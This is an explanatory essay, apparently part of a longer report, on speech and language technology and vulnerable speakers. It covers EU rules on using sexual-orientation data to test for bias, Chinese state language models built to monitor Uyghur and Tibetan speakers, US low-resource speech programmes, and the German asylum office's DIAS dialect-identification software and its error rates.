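The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers data that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of someone's partner. A recording in which a man mentions his husband could therefore be covered even if it isn't labelled with his sexual orientation. The ban does not name gender identity, but it does cover medical details, which records of a transition often include.

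These rules make it hard for a company to find out whether its product fails gay users. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore allowed developers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The justification, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 70*, is that protecting people from discrimination is a matter of substantial public interest. Most dictation and cloning programs are probably not high-risk, so this permission would not have helped their makers.

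The European Commission then proposed, in a text available from the Austrian Parliament, to extend the permission to the developers and users of all AI systems and models, and to relax the test from strictly necessary use to necessary use. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test and to limit the scope clearly, the National Law Review reported. The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary from 27 July, explains that the permission now covers all AI systems and models but still applies only where the use is strictly necessary.

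Under Article 4a, the new provision, the developer of a high-risk system must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). This should be easy to show for gay voice, since the loss occurs in synthetic voices. The original permission, analysed by van Bekkum (2025) in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, also barred developers from passing the data to anyone else and required them to delete it once they had corrected the bias. A public collection of labelled voices could not meet such terms.

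The law permits companies to measure bias but does not oblige queer people to help them. To make its system fair, a company that has no labels may be tempted to guess its users' sexuality from their voices or messages, and so build a tool that detects sexual orientation. University researchers gain less from the change. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so researchers working on those systems still need consent or another exception under the GDPR. A separate proposal to change Europe's data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

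### The cost of not measuring

Unless someone records who is queer, nobody can show that a product works worse for queer people, and its maker has little reason to fix it. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) examined six English speech collections that developers use, or might use, to test for unfairness. Identifiably trans and non-binary speakers made up between 0 and 1.4% of each. The collection with the highest share had about 80 among some 5,600 speakers, while Common Voice had none among almost 95,000. The makers of another collection, at Meta, left out their few non-binary speakers because they feared so small a group would skew the results.

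The little evidence available suggests that speech technology works less well for gender-expansive speakers. In an older version of Common Voice, where speakers could give their gender as "other", every recogniser that researchers tested did worse on those speakers. But there were only 8 to 86 of them, depending on the language, so the researchers treated the result as preliminary. All four people who wrote the audit list Meta as an employer or affiliation, and Meta would benefit from better data, but their argument does not depend on that. XTTS produced worse clones for gender-expansive speakers, which could be discovered only with recordings from people who had described their own gender.

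A larger open collection is still unlikely to close the gap. Common Voice's count of zero cannot mean that no trans person has contributed. Its form offers "male", "female", "non-binary" and "transgender" as separate choices, so a trans woman who sees herself simply as a woman will tick "female". Others presumably leave the question blank because they do not want a public file to out them.

Small, closed collections have done better. The gender-expansive recordings that Francis and colleagues used come from the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus, which has 14 speakers. Researchers from the queer community recruited the speakers by word of mouth and social media and let them describe their gender in their own words. Anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher and explain why. Fourteen speakers are enough to expose a large failure in a system, but not a small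 one. Meta releases two of its collections on the condition that people use them only to test systems, not to train them, and a queer collection could set the same rule. The rule would be hard to enforce once copies were circulating, which is another reason to keep the number of users small.

Some checks on voice cloning need no labels. The maker of a medical voice program could play each user the clone alongside the original recording, ask whether it still sounds like them, and let them adjust it or try a different sample. The company would not learn how well cloning works for gay men as a group, but a man whose clone sounded too straight could get it changed without telling anyone why.

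## Uyghur and Tibetan: language models a state builds to monitor speakers

Queer people who keep their voices out of a labelled collection do so partly because they fear what a future government might do with it. Uyghurs and Tibetans in China have reason to fear their current government, which is paying for technology in their languages. By many estimates, the authorities in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, have held a million or more people since about 2017 in camps that China calls vocational training centres. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that Chinese institutions are building language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean so that the state can monitor what people say in those languages.

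They wrote the report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government and gets much of its money from the country's defence department. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for it. Both organisations are critical of China, but readers can check many of the claims because the endnotes cite the Chinese institutions' own web pages.

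### Research at Minzu University

Most of the evidence comes from Minzu University of China in Beijing, which specialises in the country's ethnic minorities. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory there for "ethnic language intelligent analysis and security governance". The laboratory develops language models in all four languages, and its website lists monitoring online opinion as a research priority. The laboratory justifies this by saying that people "with ulterior motives" spread false information on social media to undermine ethnic unity.

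According to the website, researchers collect posts from minority regions and from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. They analyse text, pictures, emoticons and videos. The eventual goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that finds and follows topics, gives early warnings and helps officials decide what to do. The laboratory claims to have large knowledge bases in more than ten minority languages and has formed a consortium with six regional universities to share data. Ryan and colleagues give no figures for the number of posts or recordings.

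A second centre at the university monitors minority-language resources for the government. It has received state grants to track topics of online opinion across Tibetan and Chinese, and across Mongolian and Chinese. Its researchers also publish ordinary language technology, such as the general-purpose model in *MiLMo* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

| Project | Declared purpose | Stage, according to the documents |
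|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition and translation in seven languages, by a state translation bureau | Communication between ethnic groups | Available since January 2020 |
| Uyghur translation app, by the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Education and cultural exchange | Available since 2021 |
| Opinion "prevention and control" platform, at the Minzu University laboratory | Monitoring and early warning | Research goal |
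| Opinion tracking in Tibetan and Mongolian, at the Minzu University centre | Finding and following topics online | Funded research |
| Tibetan language model project, by the city of Lhasa | Development and "long-term stability" | Call for projects in June 2025 |

The intention to monitor is therefore official and public. There is less evidence that anyone already uses these models to monitor speakers. Ryan and colleagues write in their summary that the government is "in some cases already testing" such systems, but they do not identify a test in their chapter on minority languages. They also write that the state supports minority-language models for the explicit purpose of monitoring. That is true of the Minzu University laboratory, but the translation tools had other declared purposes.

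Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Ryan and colleagues say that another Minzu University centre has worked directly with companies that built the surveillance system in Xinjiang. Their example is a paper on a Tibetan-language AI system, written with an engineer from the camera maker Hikvision. According to the endnote, the system plays Jiu, a Tibetan board game. They also say that a researcher elsewhere in Beijing had helped the crackdown in Xinjiang, but the endnote for that claim cites the same paper.

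The claim about speakers abroad is also partly an inference. More than a million Uyghurs live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan communities in India and Nepal. The laboratory's plan to collect posts from Belt and Road countries could easily include them. A 2022 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence also describes language barriers as an obstacle to counterterrorism and intelligence work in neighbouring countries. Fergus Ryan, the report's first author, said in *The state is using generative AI to engineer reality through informational gaslighting*, a March 2026 interview with the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, that China was expanding its minority-language monitoring software throughout Belt and Road countries. However, the documents in his report show only a plan to do this.

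### Scarce data as partial protection

Chinese internet companies must police what their users post, and they do much of this with Chinese-language models. According to official figures, China has 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have had little commercial reason to build good models for their languages. Ryan and colleagues conclude that millions of people post in languages that automatic censorship cannot filter.

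Companies have therefore needed human readers. In August 2025 a recruitment site advertised a job in the eastern city of Quzhou reviewing content in Tibetan and Uyghur, for 5,000 to 7,000 yuan a month (roughly $700 to $1,000), with no experience required. At ten seconds a post, one person would need 347 eight-hour days to read a million posts.

This protected people from mass searches, but not from a policeman who stopped them and had a Uyghur-speaking colleague read their phone. The protection was an accidental result of a shortage that also left them without good dictation or translation.

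The protection is already weakening. In *TLUE* (2025), a test of Tibetan, most language models scored worse than random guessing. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 out of 100 on basic Tibetan tasks and 68 on Uyghur ones, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48 on both. Mongolian in its traditional script remains harder, with scores of 65 for Gemini and 28 for DeepSeek. All these models are now about a year old. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the newer one shows that a commercial company can make a fairly capable model without a special state project. If Chinese companies catch up, their censorship tools will probably improve too.

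Developers can also get around the shortage without collecting anything from speakers. For *CUTE*, Zhuang and Sun (2025) machine-translated Chinese web text into Uyghur, Tibetan and English. Their collection, which anyone may download, has about 15 gigabytes of Uyghur and 23 of Tibetan, which they report is ten times as much as the largest earlier open collection. Native speakers rated samples of the translations at an average of 8.5 out of 10 for Uyghur and 8.6 for Tibetan, compared with 9.1 for English.

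A model trained on this text learns to express in Uyghur what people write on the Chinese web, minus the sensitive material that a filter removed. It learns much less about how Uyghurs joke, pray or refer indirectly to forbidden subjects. To monitor those conversations well, a developer still needs real posts and recordings.

### From a voice message to a search result

Suppose a Tibetan herder in Qinghai sends his cousin a voice message about a school closure. Without speech recognition software, an official who wants to know what people think of the closure has to find someone who understands the herder's dialect to listen to messages one by one.

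A developer first needs a corpus. The recogniser learns which sounds go with which syllables from transcribed recordings, and which words are likely to follow one another from a large body of text. Tibetan makes this difficult. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards the Roof of the World* that speakers of the three main dialect groups have trouble understanding each other, so a recogniser trained on Lhasa speech may fail on the herder's Amdo dialect. Written Tibetan marks where syllables end but not where words do, so software usually divides the text into words before further processing.

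The recogniser then turns the message into text and notes when each word occurs. It can also store its second and third guesses, so that a search finds "school" even if the best guess was another word. An index links every word to the messages that contain it, so the official can type "school" and get a list, which may include messages from years ago if the company kept them. A better recogniser therefore also exposes what people said before their messages could be searched.

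A sentiment classifier, which guesses whether a text is positive or negative, can pick out angry messages that a keyword search misses because they avoid the obvious words. Yusup, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Resource Construction and Ensemble Learning Based Sentiment Analysis*, built one for Uyghur with very little Uyghur data. They split Chinese sentences that already had sentiment labels into parts, tested each part with a model trained on the others, and kept the sentences the model got right. They used a commercial tool to translate these into Uyghur, and a language expert quickly checked the translations. The classifier combines five small neural networks and is right 82% of the time.

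Yusup and colleagues present this as basic research on a language with few resources. Their filter removed the sentences that confused the model, so accuracy on real posts would probably be lower. But even a mediocre classifier saves a censor much of the reading. If 1,000 of a million posts criticise the authorities, a classifier that judges 82% of each kind correctly flags 820 of the critical posts and 179,820 harmless ones. The censor can read the flagged posts in 63 days, instead of 347 days for the full million, and misses only 180 critical posts. For each critical post the classifier finds, the censor also reads about 219 harmless posts by other people.

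### Voice samples in Xinjiang

A stored voice sample can help identify who was speaking on a borrowed phone, which a transcript may not show. Human Rights Watch's *China voice biometric collection threatens privacy* (2017) traced the collection of such samples through police reports and purchasing documents. The Ministry of Public Security began a national voice database in 2012. By 2015, police in Anhui, a pilot province in eastern China, had 70,000 samples, few compared with the more than one billion faces and 40 million people's DNA in other police databases.

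Police bureaus in Xinjiang bought voice-collection systems in 2016, after receiving an official notice to gather three-dimensional portraits, voice patterns and DNA. One police station reported that its front-line officers had monthly quotas for biometric collection. Passport applicants had to give a voice sample. In 2017 police in Zhengzhou, some 2,500 kilometres from Xinjiang's capital, reported taking samples from Uyghur migrants. The databases link a voice to an identity number, and through it to the person's ethnicity, home address and hotel stays.

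The designated supplier was iFlytek, which Human Rights Watch said produced 80% of the country's speech recognition technology. The company advertised keyword spotting for "public security" and said it could develop systems for Tibetan and Uyghur. It did not answer Human Rights Watch's letter. An expert told the organisation that a system could at that time monitor at most 50 phone lines at once for one person's voice. Computing is now much cheaper, so the limit must be far higher.

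*Eradicating ideological viruses*, a later Human Rights Watch report reposted by the website neweurasia, said that voice samples were being collected in Xinjiang compulsorily and on a mass scale. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2019) found a 2016 notice naming an iFlytek subsidiary as sole supplier of 25 voice-collection systems to police in the city of Kashgar. Another subsidiary had signed a cooperation agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration. Biometric Update reported that the United States restricted exports to iFlytek and 27 other organisations in October 2019. Ryan and colleagues identify iFlytek as a major supplier of language-model systems to Chinese police, courts and prisons. There appears to be no public figure for how many Uyghur voices the police hold, and no independent test of how reliably the software matches them.

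### SunshineGLM and what Tibetans could do with it

Chinese accounts of the new Tibetan models are about services rather than surveillance. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language foundation model launched in Lhasa* (2025) reports that a team at Xizang University (Tibet University) launched SunshineGLM on 19 November 2025. The team trained it on about 28.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Tibetan, including news, law, medicine, philosophy, Chinese and English translations, and dictionary entries. Nyima Tashi, the chief scientist, said the public would get access once regulators had registered the model. Xinhua suggests adapting it for agriculture, tourism, education, Tibetan medicine and high-altitude healthcare.

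The developers describe it more modestly in *Yangguang Qingyan*. They started from GLM-4.5, a general model from the Chinese company Zhipu, trained it further on Tibetan and then taught it to follow instructions. They say the model is now usable at a basic level for answering questions, explaining terms, holding conversations and translating.

Even a model with modest abilities could help an older woman who reads only Tibetan understand a hospital letter, a farmer get advice about a sick yak, or a teacher prepare lessons on subjects with few Tibetan textbooks. Children may need such help more as schools teach less in Tibetan. The state is paying for software in Uyghur and Tibetan while reducing their use in schools. In *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law*, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, writes that a new national law expands education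 in Mandarin and weakens protection for both languages.

ASPI's chapter on minority languages does not mention SunshineGLM, and neither Chinese account mentions monitoring. But anyone who can run the model could use it to sort or summarise Tibetan posts, because this requires the same command of Tibetan as answering a farmer's questions.

Registration affects the answers Tibetans will get from such a model. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard that requires companies to screen their training data for "illegal or undesirable" information and test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political ones. A registered model will presumably either give the official answer to questions about the Dalai Lama or not answer them.

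In March 2026, the Lhasa company Choknor launched DeepZang, the first Tibetan model to complete national registration. China Daily reports that it has more than 30,500 hours of voice data in the three main dialects. That is nearly as much speech as version 22 of Common Voice had in 137 languages. It is unclear who the speakers were or what they agreed to. The company's chairman, Tenzin Norbu, hoped the model would help prevent the spread of "distorted ideologies and values", according to Tibetan Review's *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (2026). Even so, the Tibetan commentator Tsering Passang says DeepZang is, on its face, "a welcome and necessary development" (*DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI*, 2026).

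### Babel and LORELEI

American security agencies had also been paying for tools to search material in languages with little data. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called Babel. Its stated aim was to develop speech recognition that engineers could adapt quickly to any language, so that analysts could search very large amounts of recorded speech. Contractors collected phone conversations in about 25 languages, including Pashto, Kurdish, Kazakh and Mongolian. Each year the organisers kept one language secret until the test began, to see how fast the teams could build a system for it.

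The programme scored the systems on how well they found keywords, not on whole transcripts:

TWV = 1 − (P_miss + 999.9 × P_FA)

TWV stands for term-weighted value, a score averaged over many keywords. P_miss is the share of a word's real occurrences that the system misses, and P_FA is roughly the number of false alarms per second of speech. A perfect system scores 1, and Babel's first target was only 0.3. A system could reach that target while missing 60% of the occurrences if it raised no more than about four false alarms per keyword in ten hours of speech.

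A dictation program that missed 60% of words would be useless, but an analyst searching thousands of hours of calls for a name would find a system that caught four in ten mentions very useful. A small amount of data can therefore make recordings in a language searchable long before there is enough to build a tool its speakers would want. This means a shortage of data may not protect speakers until the technology is good enough to help them.

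The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research agency, began LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents) in 2015. Its stated aim was to let officials understand what was happening in a disaster, epidemic or other crisis soon after it began, even if the people affected spoke a language for which no software existed.

Uyghur was the surprise language in the programme's 2016 evaluation. Research teams had a few weeks, a limited amount of text and some time with native speakers to translate Uyghur documents, find the names of people and places, and identify urgent situations. These situations included needs for water, shelter or medical care, as well as civil unrest and terrorism. A security service can therefore use the same system to locate protests that a relief agency uses to find people without water.

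Police in Xinjiang were buying their voice-collection systems in the same year. There is no evidence that the United States used LORELEI against Uyghurs, and the programme was much less dangerous to them because the United States had no police force in their towns. But Uyghurs as a community had no more say in the American programme than in the Chinese ones. The research also spread beyond its original purpose when Facebook used Babel recordings to train XLSR-53, a speech model it released in 2020 for anyone to adapt.

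### What to publish when speakers cannot refuse

A Uyghur in Kashgar cannot safely refuse a police officer who wants a voice sample. She also cannot freely agree to join a foreign university's project, because contact with foreigners may bring her under suspicion. Exiles are freer to consent, but a recording may identify them and endanger relatives at home. China has no independent Uyghur or Tibetan institution that could give collective consent. Exile organisations can reasonably decide on recordings of their own members, but they have a weaker claim to decide for people they cannot consult.

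Published research has hardly dealt with the use of language models to monitor Uyghur and Tibetan speakers. Cao and colleagues examined 140 English-language papers on Tibetan language technology and classed none under ethics, bias and fairness. First authors based in China wrote 87% of the papers, and they could hardly criticise the security uses without risk to themselves. Cao and colleagues, half of whom work at Minzu University, recommend more attention to responsible research and more community participation. They also want more open data, since only 29% of the papers came with public data, code or models, but they do not discuss what the police might do with it.

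Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician in Belgium, has spent years challenging papers that used DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans, and journals have retracted some of them over doubts about consent. This is a partial precedent for language conferences, which could ask where recordings came from and whether the speakers could have said no. One reason to ask is THUYG-20, a free collection of Uyghur speech that researchers at Tsinghua and Xinjiang universities released in 2015, with a companion dataset for recognising individual speakers.

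A licence is of little use here. Te Hiku could try to sue a company that broke its terms, but no Chinese court is likely to stop the police from using a dataset because its licence prohibits surveillance. Researchers have to decide before publication whether to release the data, and can start by asking what it would add to what the state already has. Twenty hours of exiles reading from novels would add little to DeepZang's 30,500 hours. Private conversations in an exile community, or a list of coded phrases with their meanings, could help the authorities much more. So could posts labelled by their attitude to the government, which would be better training data for a classifier than translated Chinese sentences.

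Researchers could therefore publish dictionaries, school texts and translations of public documents, and keep conversations and speaker labels private. They could also release a translation model that runs on a phone without releasing the recordings used to train it. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the police can download and run the model too.

Publishing nothing would also do harm. Journalists and human rights researchers need to translate testimony and leaked documents, and Uyghur families abroad want their children to read and write the language. If outsiders stopped working on Uyghur and Tibetan, the Chinese projects would continue, and speakers would have to rely more on models whose answers Chinese regulators have approved.

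Tibetan exiles have built an alternative at the Monlam Tibetan IT Research Centre in Dharamshala, India, which was working on Tibetan AI before DeepZang appeared, according to Phayul's *China's 'first Tibetan AI' claim contested as Dharamshala's Monlam AI predates DeepZang*. A centre run by exiles can ask contributors what they would accept, and its AI can answer questions that a registered model must avoid. The centre also has to decide, for each tool and each recording, whether the benefit to Tibetans is worth giving the same material to the people who monitor them.

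## Asylum seekers in Germany: a dialect test that more data would make more accurate

Police in Xinjiang collect Uyghurs' voices to identify and monitor them. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) records asylum seekers for the narrower purpose of checking whether they come from where they say they do. Since 2017 it has used software called DIAS (short for "dialect identification assistant" in German), which estimates from a recording which regional variety a person speaks. A wrong estimate can make a truthful asylum seeker appear to be lying. The obvious way to reduce these errors is to train the software on more recordings of speakers of the same variety.

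### Two minutes on the telephone

Germany has used linguists to check claims of origin since the 1990s, according to DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017). More than a million people applied for asylum there in 2015 and 2016, many without a passport. *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017) reported that officials feared some applicants from other Arab countries were claiming to be Syrian. BAMF had granted protection to Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had pretended to be Syrian. Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* lists that scandal among the pressures that led to the new software.

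Staff use DIAS on applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport or equivalent, or whose documents look doubtful. They normally run the test when the person lodges the application, before the interview about why they fled. BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a tutorial for staff, describes the steps. The official types in the applicant's file number, and the system rings a telephone in the office. An interpreter passes on the instructions. The official then hands over the receiver, and the applicant talks for at least two minutes in their mother tongue, usually describing a picture. If the recording is too noisy or contains too little speech, the official should repeat it. The report goes automatically into the case file.

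The test result is a set of percentages, for instance 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The interviewer uses them to prepare questions about the applicant's origin. If the result points to a different country, the interviewer must ask the applicant about the contradiction, according to *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, an internal instruction. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) reports that BAMF's guidelines forbid officials to grant or refuse protection on this result alone.

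### Whether an applicant can refuse or object

BAMF does not rely on consent. The Asylum Act allows it to record applicants' speech to establish their origin, provided it tells them beforehand, and obliges them to cooperate. The internal instruction allows staff to ask for a sample and sets out no penalty for refusing. But Riemer and colleagues note that BAMF treats an application as withdrawn if the applicant will not hand over their phone for inspection. Someone who knows about that rule is unlikely to risk refusing when asked to describe a picture for a speech sample.

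Applicants can dispute the result at the interview and offer other evidence, but they cannot insist on a second opinion. If doubts remain, BAMF may commission an outside linguist, who works from a new recording of about 30 minutes. BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that linguists and native speakers do not recheck the DIAS results.

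A rejected applicant can go to court, but would find it hard to show that DIAS decided the outcome. Juliane Beck writes in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) that BAMF cannot say precisely how much weight a DIAS report carries in a decision. In June 2026 no court cases about DIAS were pending. The federal government told parliament in 2018 that it did not know how many applicants whose claims DIAS had contradicted were later rejected.

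### How the software guesses a dialect

DIAS combines several methods. One reduces the recording to an i-vector, a list of numbers much like the speaker embedding in a voice-cloning program. A dialect system is designed to detect what speakers from one region share in these numbers and to disregard what is peculiar to one person's voice. DIAS also analyses sentence structure and counts speech sounds. The classical Arabic "q", for example, is pronounced as a catch in the throat in Damascus and Cairo but as a "g" in the Gulf and much of Iraq, so a speaker who uses many "g" sounds is less likely to come from central Damascus.

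The software then compares the recording with a statistical model of each dialect. Systems of this kind usually turn the comparison into percentages with Bayes' rule:

P(d | x) = P(x | d) × P(d) / Σ P(x | k) × P(k)

Here x is the recording and d is one dialect. P(x | d) measures how well the recording fits the model of that dialect, and P(d) is the dialect's assumed frequency. The sum runs over every dialect k that the system has a model for. Because the results must add up to 100%, someone whose dialect has no model can get a high percentage for the closest model, even if it fits poorly. DIAS is supposed to return "other dialect" or "other language" then. But Nicolas Chevreux, an asylum adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans, told the journalist Deana Mrkaja that Vietnamese had appeared in some reports (Mrkaja, 2025, *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*), probably because it is one of the 19 background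 languages that DIAS uses for comparison.

Even a perfect dialect recogniser could not determine where some people come from. A BAMF official gave the sociologist Stephan Scheel the example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border. People on both sides of the border speak the same dialect, but Syrians could expect protection at the time and Jordanians could not. The Levantine category also covers Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, so a Lebanese man who claimed to be Syrian would probably pass the test, while a woman from eastern Syria might fail it because many people there sound more like Iraqis.

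Mark Liberman, an American computational linguist, told Mrkaja that many people also speak several varieties and mix them. A Yemeni who grew up in Saudi Arabia or a Syrian who spent years in Egypt may speak with features of both countries' dialects. Manzotti adds that speech reflects where and among whom a person has lived, which may not match their legal nationality. The daughter of Syrian refugees in Beirut can be a Syrian citizen and sound Lebanese.

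People also change how they speak to suit the listener, which linguists call accommodation. An applicant who has just spoken to an interpreter from another country may shift towards the interpreter's dialect. Others may use the formal Arabic of schools and television news because they are in a government office. Both are ordinary politeness, but they give the software less evidence of where the person grew up. BAMF told Beck that it does not usually test people who stutter or lisp. An official who does not speak the applicant's language could easily miss a stutter, especially one the applicant has learned to hide.

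### Whose recordings trained it

In April 2022, Ozkul sent BAMF eight questions for a research project on algorithmic fairness (*BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*, 2022). BAMF replied that most of the training data came from linguistic institutions that collect speech samples. It refused to release its data-protection assessment because, it said, applicants who knew how DIAS worked could practise the sounds and sentence patterns of a country more favourable to their claim. If they can, the test is least effective against impostors who prepare well, and honest applicants have no reason to prepare.

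The government gave more detail a month later, in answer to questions from the opposition Left party. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* says that most of the recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American supplier of speech data that Liberman directs. A few came from Clickworker, a company that pays people for small online tasks. For Arabic, BAMF had also used its own anonymised recordings. This time the government published the number of recordings per dialect, which it had kept secret in 2018 for fear of helping people cheat.

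| Language or dialect | Training recordings | Recognition rate in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 | about 85% for all Arabic dialects together |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 | |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 | |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 | |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 | |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |
| Persian | 1,759 | 73% for Persian and Dari together |
| Dari | 614 | |

BAMF added Persian, Dari and Pashto in July 2022. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, Liberman said that drawing sharp lines between the three was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he said he was no expert on them. Dari is the Afghan variety of Persian, while Pashto is a separate language, so his doubt is more convincing for Persian and Dari than for Pashto. Yet Pashto was the one BAMF dropped in April 2023, although it had almost nine times as many recordings of Pashto as of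 Dari. A Kurdish model was also planned, but Kurdish was not among the languages in use by 2026.

The people in these recordings have had little say in how their voices are used. In 2017 BAMF paid the consortium €3,721.62 for a package of Levantine speech. Those speakers presumably expected researchers and engineers to use their voices, and probably no one mentioned asylum decisions to them. BAMF keeps the applicants' own recordings for ten years after a case is finally closed.

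### Accuracy over the years

The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) put the average success rate of DIAS at about 85%, and at over 90% for Levantine Arabic. BAMF had measured it on several hundred Arabic recordings that language experts had checked and that were not in the training data. But in 2022 the government said that the rate had been about 80% from 2017 to 2020, and had risen to 85% only after BAMF first retrained the models in 2021. Unless the two answers describe different tests, one of them is wrong. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* gave 87% in November 2023. By the government's figures, the software has got between 13% and 20% of Arabic test recordings wrong, though the government maintains that DIAS has no "error rate"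 because its results are only hints.

Human experts may be less accurate than DIAS. Tobias Bocklet of the Nuremberg Institute of Technology, which was evaluating the software, said in June 2024 that DIAS identified 86% of dialects correctly and experts just under 77%. If those figures hold up, they are the best argument for DIAS, since a tired official or a mediocre expert might otherwise make the judgement. But two years later the institute had still not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot check how long the recordings were or whether the experts could say they were unsure.

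Academic results are in the same range. *Saarland-Groningen at NADI 2025 Shared Task* (Abdullah, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a research contest on Arabic dialect speech. According to the contest's organisers, the best system in the dialect identification task was right 79.8% of the time. This suggests that telling the dialects of neighbouring countries apart, which is what an asylum official wants to do, remains difficult even for current research systems. The score does not show that DIAS is better, because the contest system had to choose among the dialects of eight countries from short clips, which is harder than choosing among five broad regions after two minutes of talk.

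DIAS also seems to work much worse for some groups than for others. The 2018 answer lists how many reports at each office failed to support the applicant's claims. In Heidelberg, 2 out of 354 reports did not support them. In Eisenhüttenstadt, where about half the people tested came from Sudan or Chad, 61 out of 112 did not. DIAS has no model for Sudanese or Chadian Arabic. Staff entered these results by hand and many are missing, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

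DIAS did not support the claimed origin of 9% of Yemeni applicants in 2021 and 72% in the first half of 2022. For Sudanese applicants, the figure rose from 46% to 71%. The government published only percentages, which could come from groups as small as 18 Yemenis and 17 Sudanese, so chance may explain part of the increases. The retrained models may also have contributed. BAMF replies that it tests only Arabic speakers who use one of the five major dialects. Beck points out in Verfassungsblog that officials would not need the test if they already knew which dialect an applicant spoke.

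### Why most contradicted people may be telling the truth

Nobody has published how many applicants lie about their origin, so the following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test, that 950 of them tell the truth, and that the test contradicts 15% of true claims and accepts 15% of false ones. It will then contradict about 143 truthful people and catch about 43 of the 50 false claims. Roughly three in four of the people it contradicts will have told the truth.

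In general, if f is the share of false claims and e the error rate, then

share of contradicted people who told the truth = (1 − f)e / [(1 − f)e + f(1 − e)]

Truthful people make up such a large share of those the test contradicts because they far outnumber people making false claims. If one claim in five were false, that share would fall to about 41%. If 5% of claims were false, it would be half with an error rate of only 5%, and about one in six with an error rate of 1%.

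In the illustration, a contradiction still raises the chance that a claim is false from 5% to 23%. That justifies asking more questions, but not disbelieving someone. BAMF's rules treat the result in roughly this way, but according to Mrkaja, training materials obtained by the transparency group FragDenStaat do not teach staff about the software's limits.

The illustrated test contradicts 18.5% of applicants. The real figures were similar, at 18% in the 2018 data, 21% in 2020, 24% in early 2022 and 19% in early 2023. This does not prove that only 5% of claims were false, because a test with a 5% error rate would also contradict about 19% of applicants if 16% of claims were false. The government's figures fit both possibilities, and the difference matters a great deal to the people contradicted.

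In the first half of 2024 the figure fell to 9%. Riemer and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but the drop shows only that a larger share of reports agreed with the applicants. BAMF also used DIAS in just 2,431 cases, down from 22,947 in the first half of 2023, so it may have been testing a different mix of people.

### Better data and a stronger test

The government's main defence is that dialect is often the only evidence of origin besides the applicant's own word. DIAS costs just under a million euros a year, and the government says it has often saved BAMF from commissioning slower and more expensive expert reports. It can also help honest applicants, such as a Syrian who lost his passport at sea and has little else to show an official. Most DIAS reports support the applicant.

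Clara Bünger, a Left party member of parliament, told AlgorithmWatch that BAMF had a "culture of distrust" and should train its staff better instead of buying fallible technology. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, wants a ban. Manzotti objects that the software produces a result before applicants have told their story, and so shapes the questions they face. Manzotti also sees a double standard, because BAMF orders the test whenever it cannot establish a person's origin beyond doubt, yet accepts evidence from software that is wrong far more often than that standard would allow.

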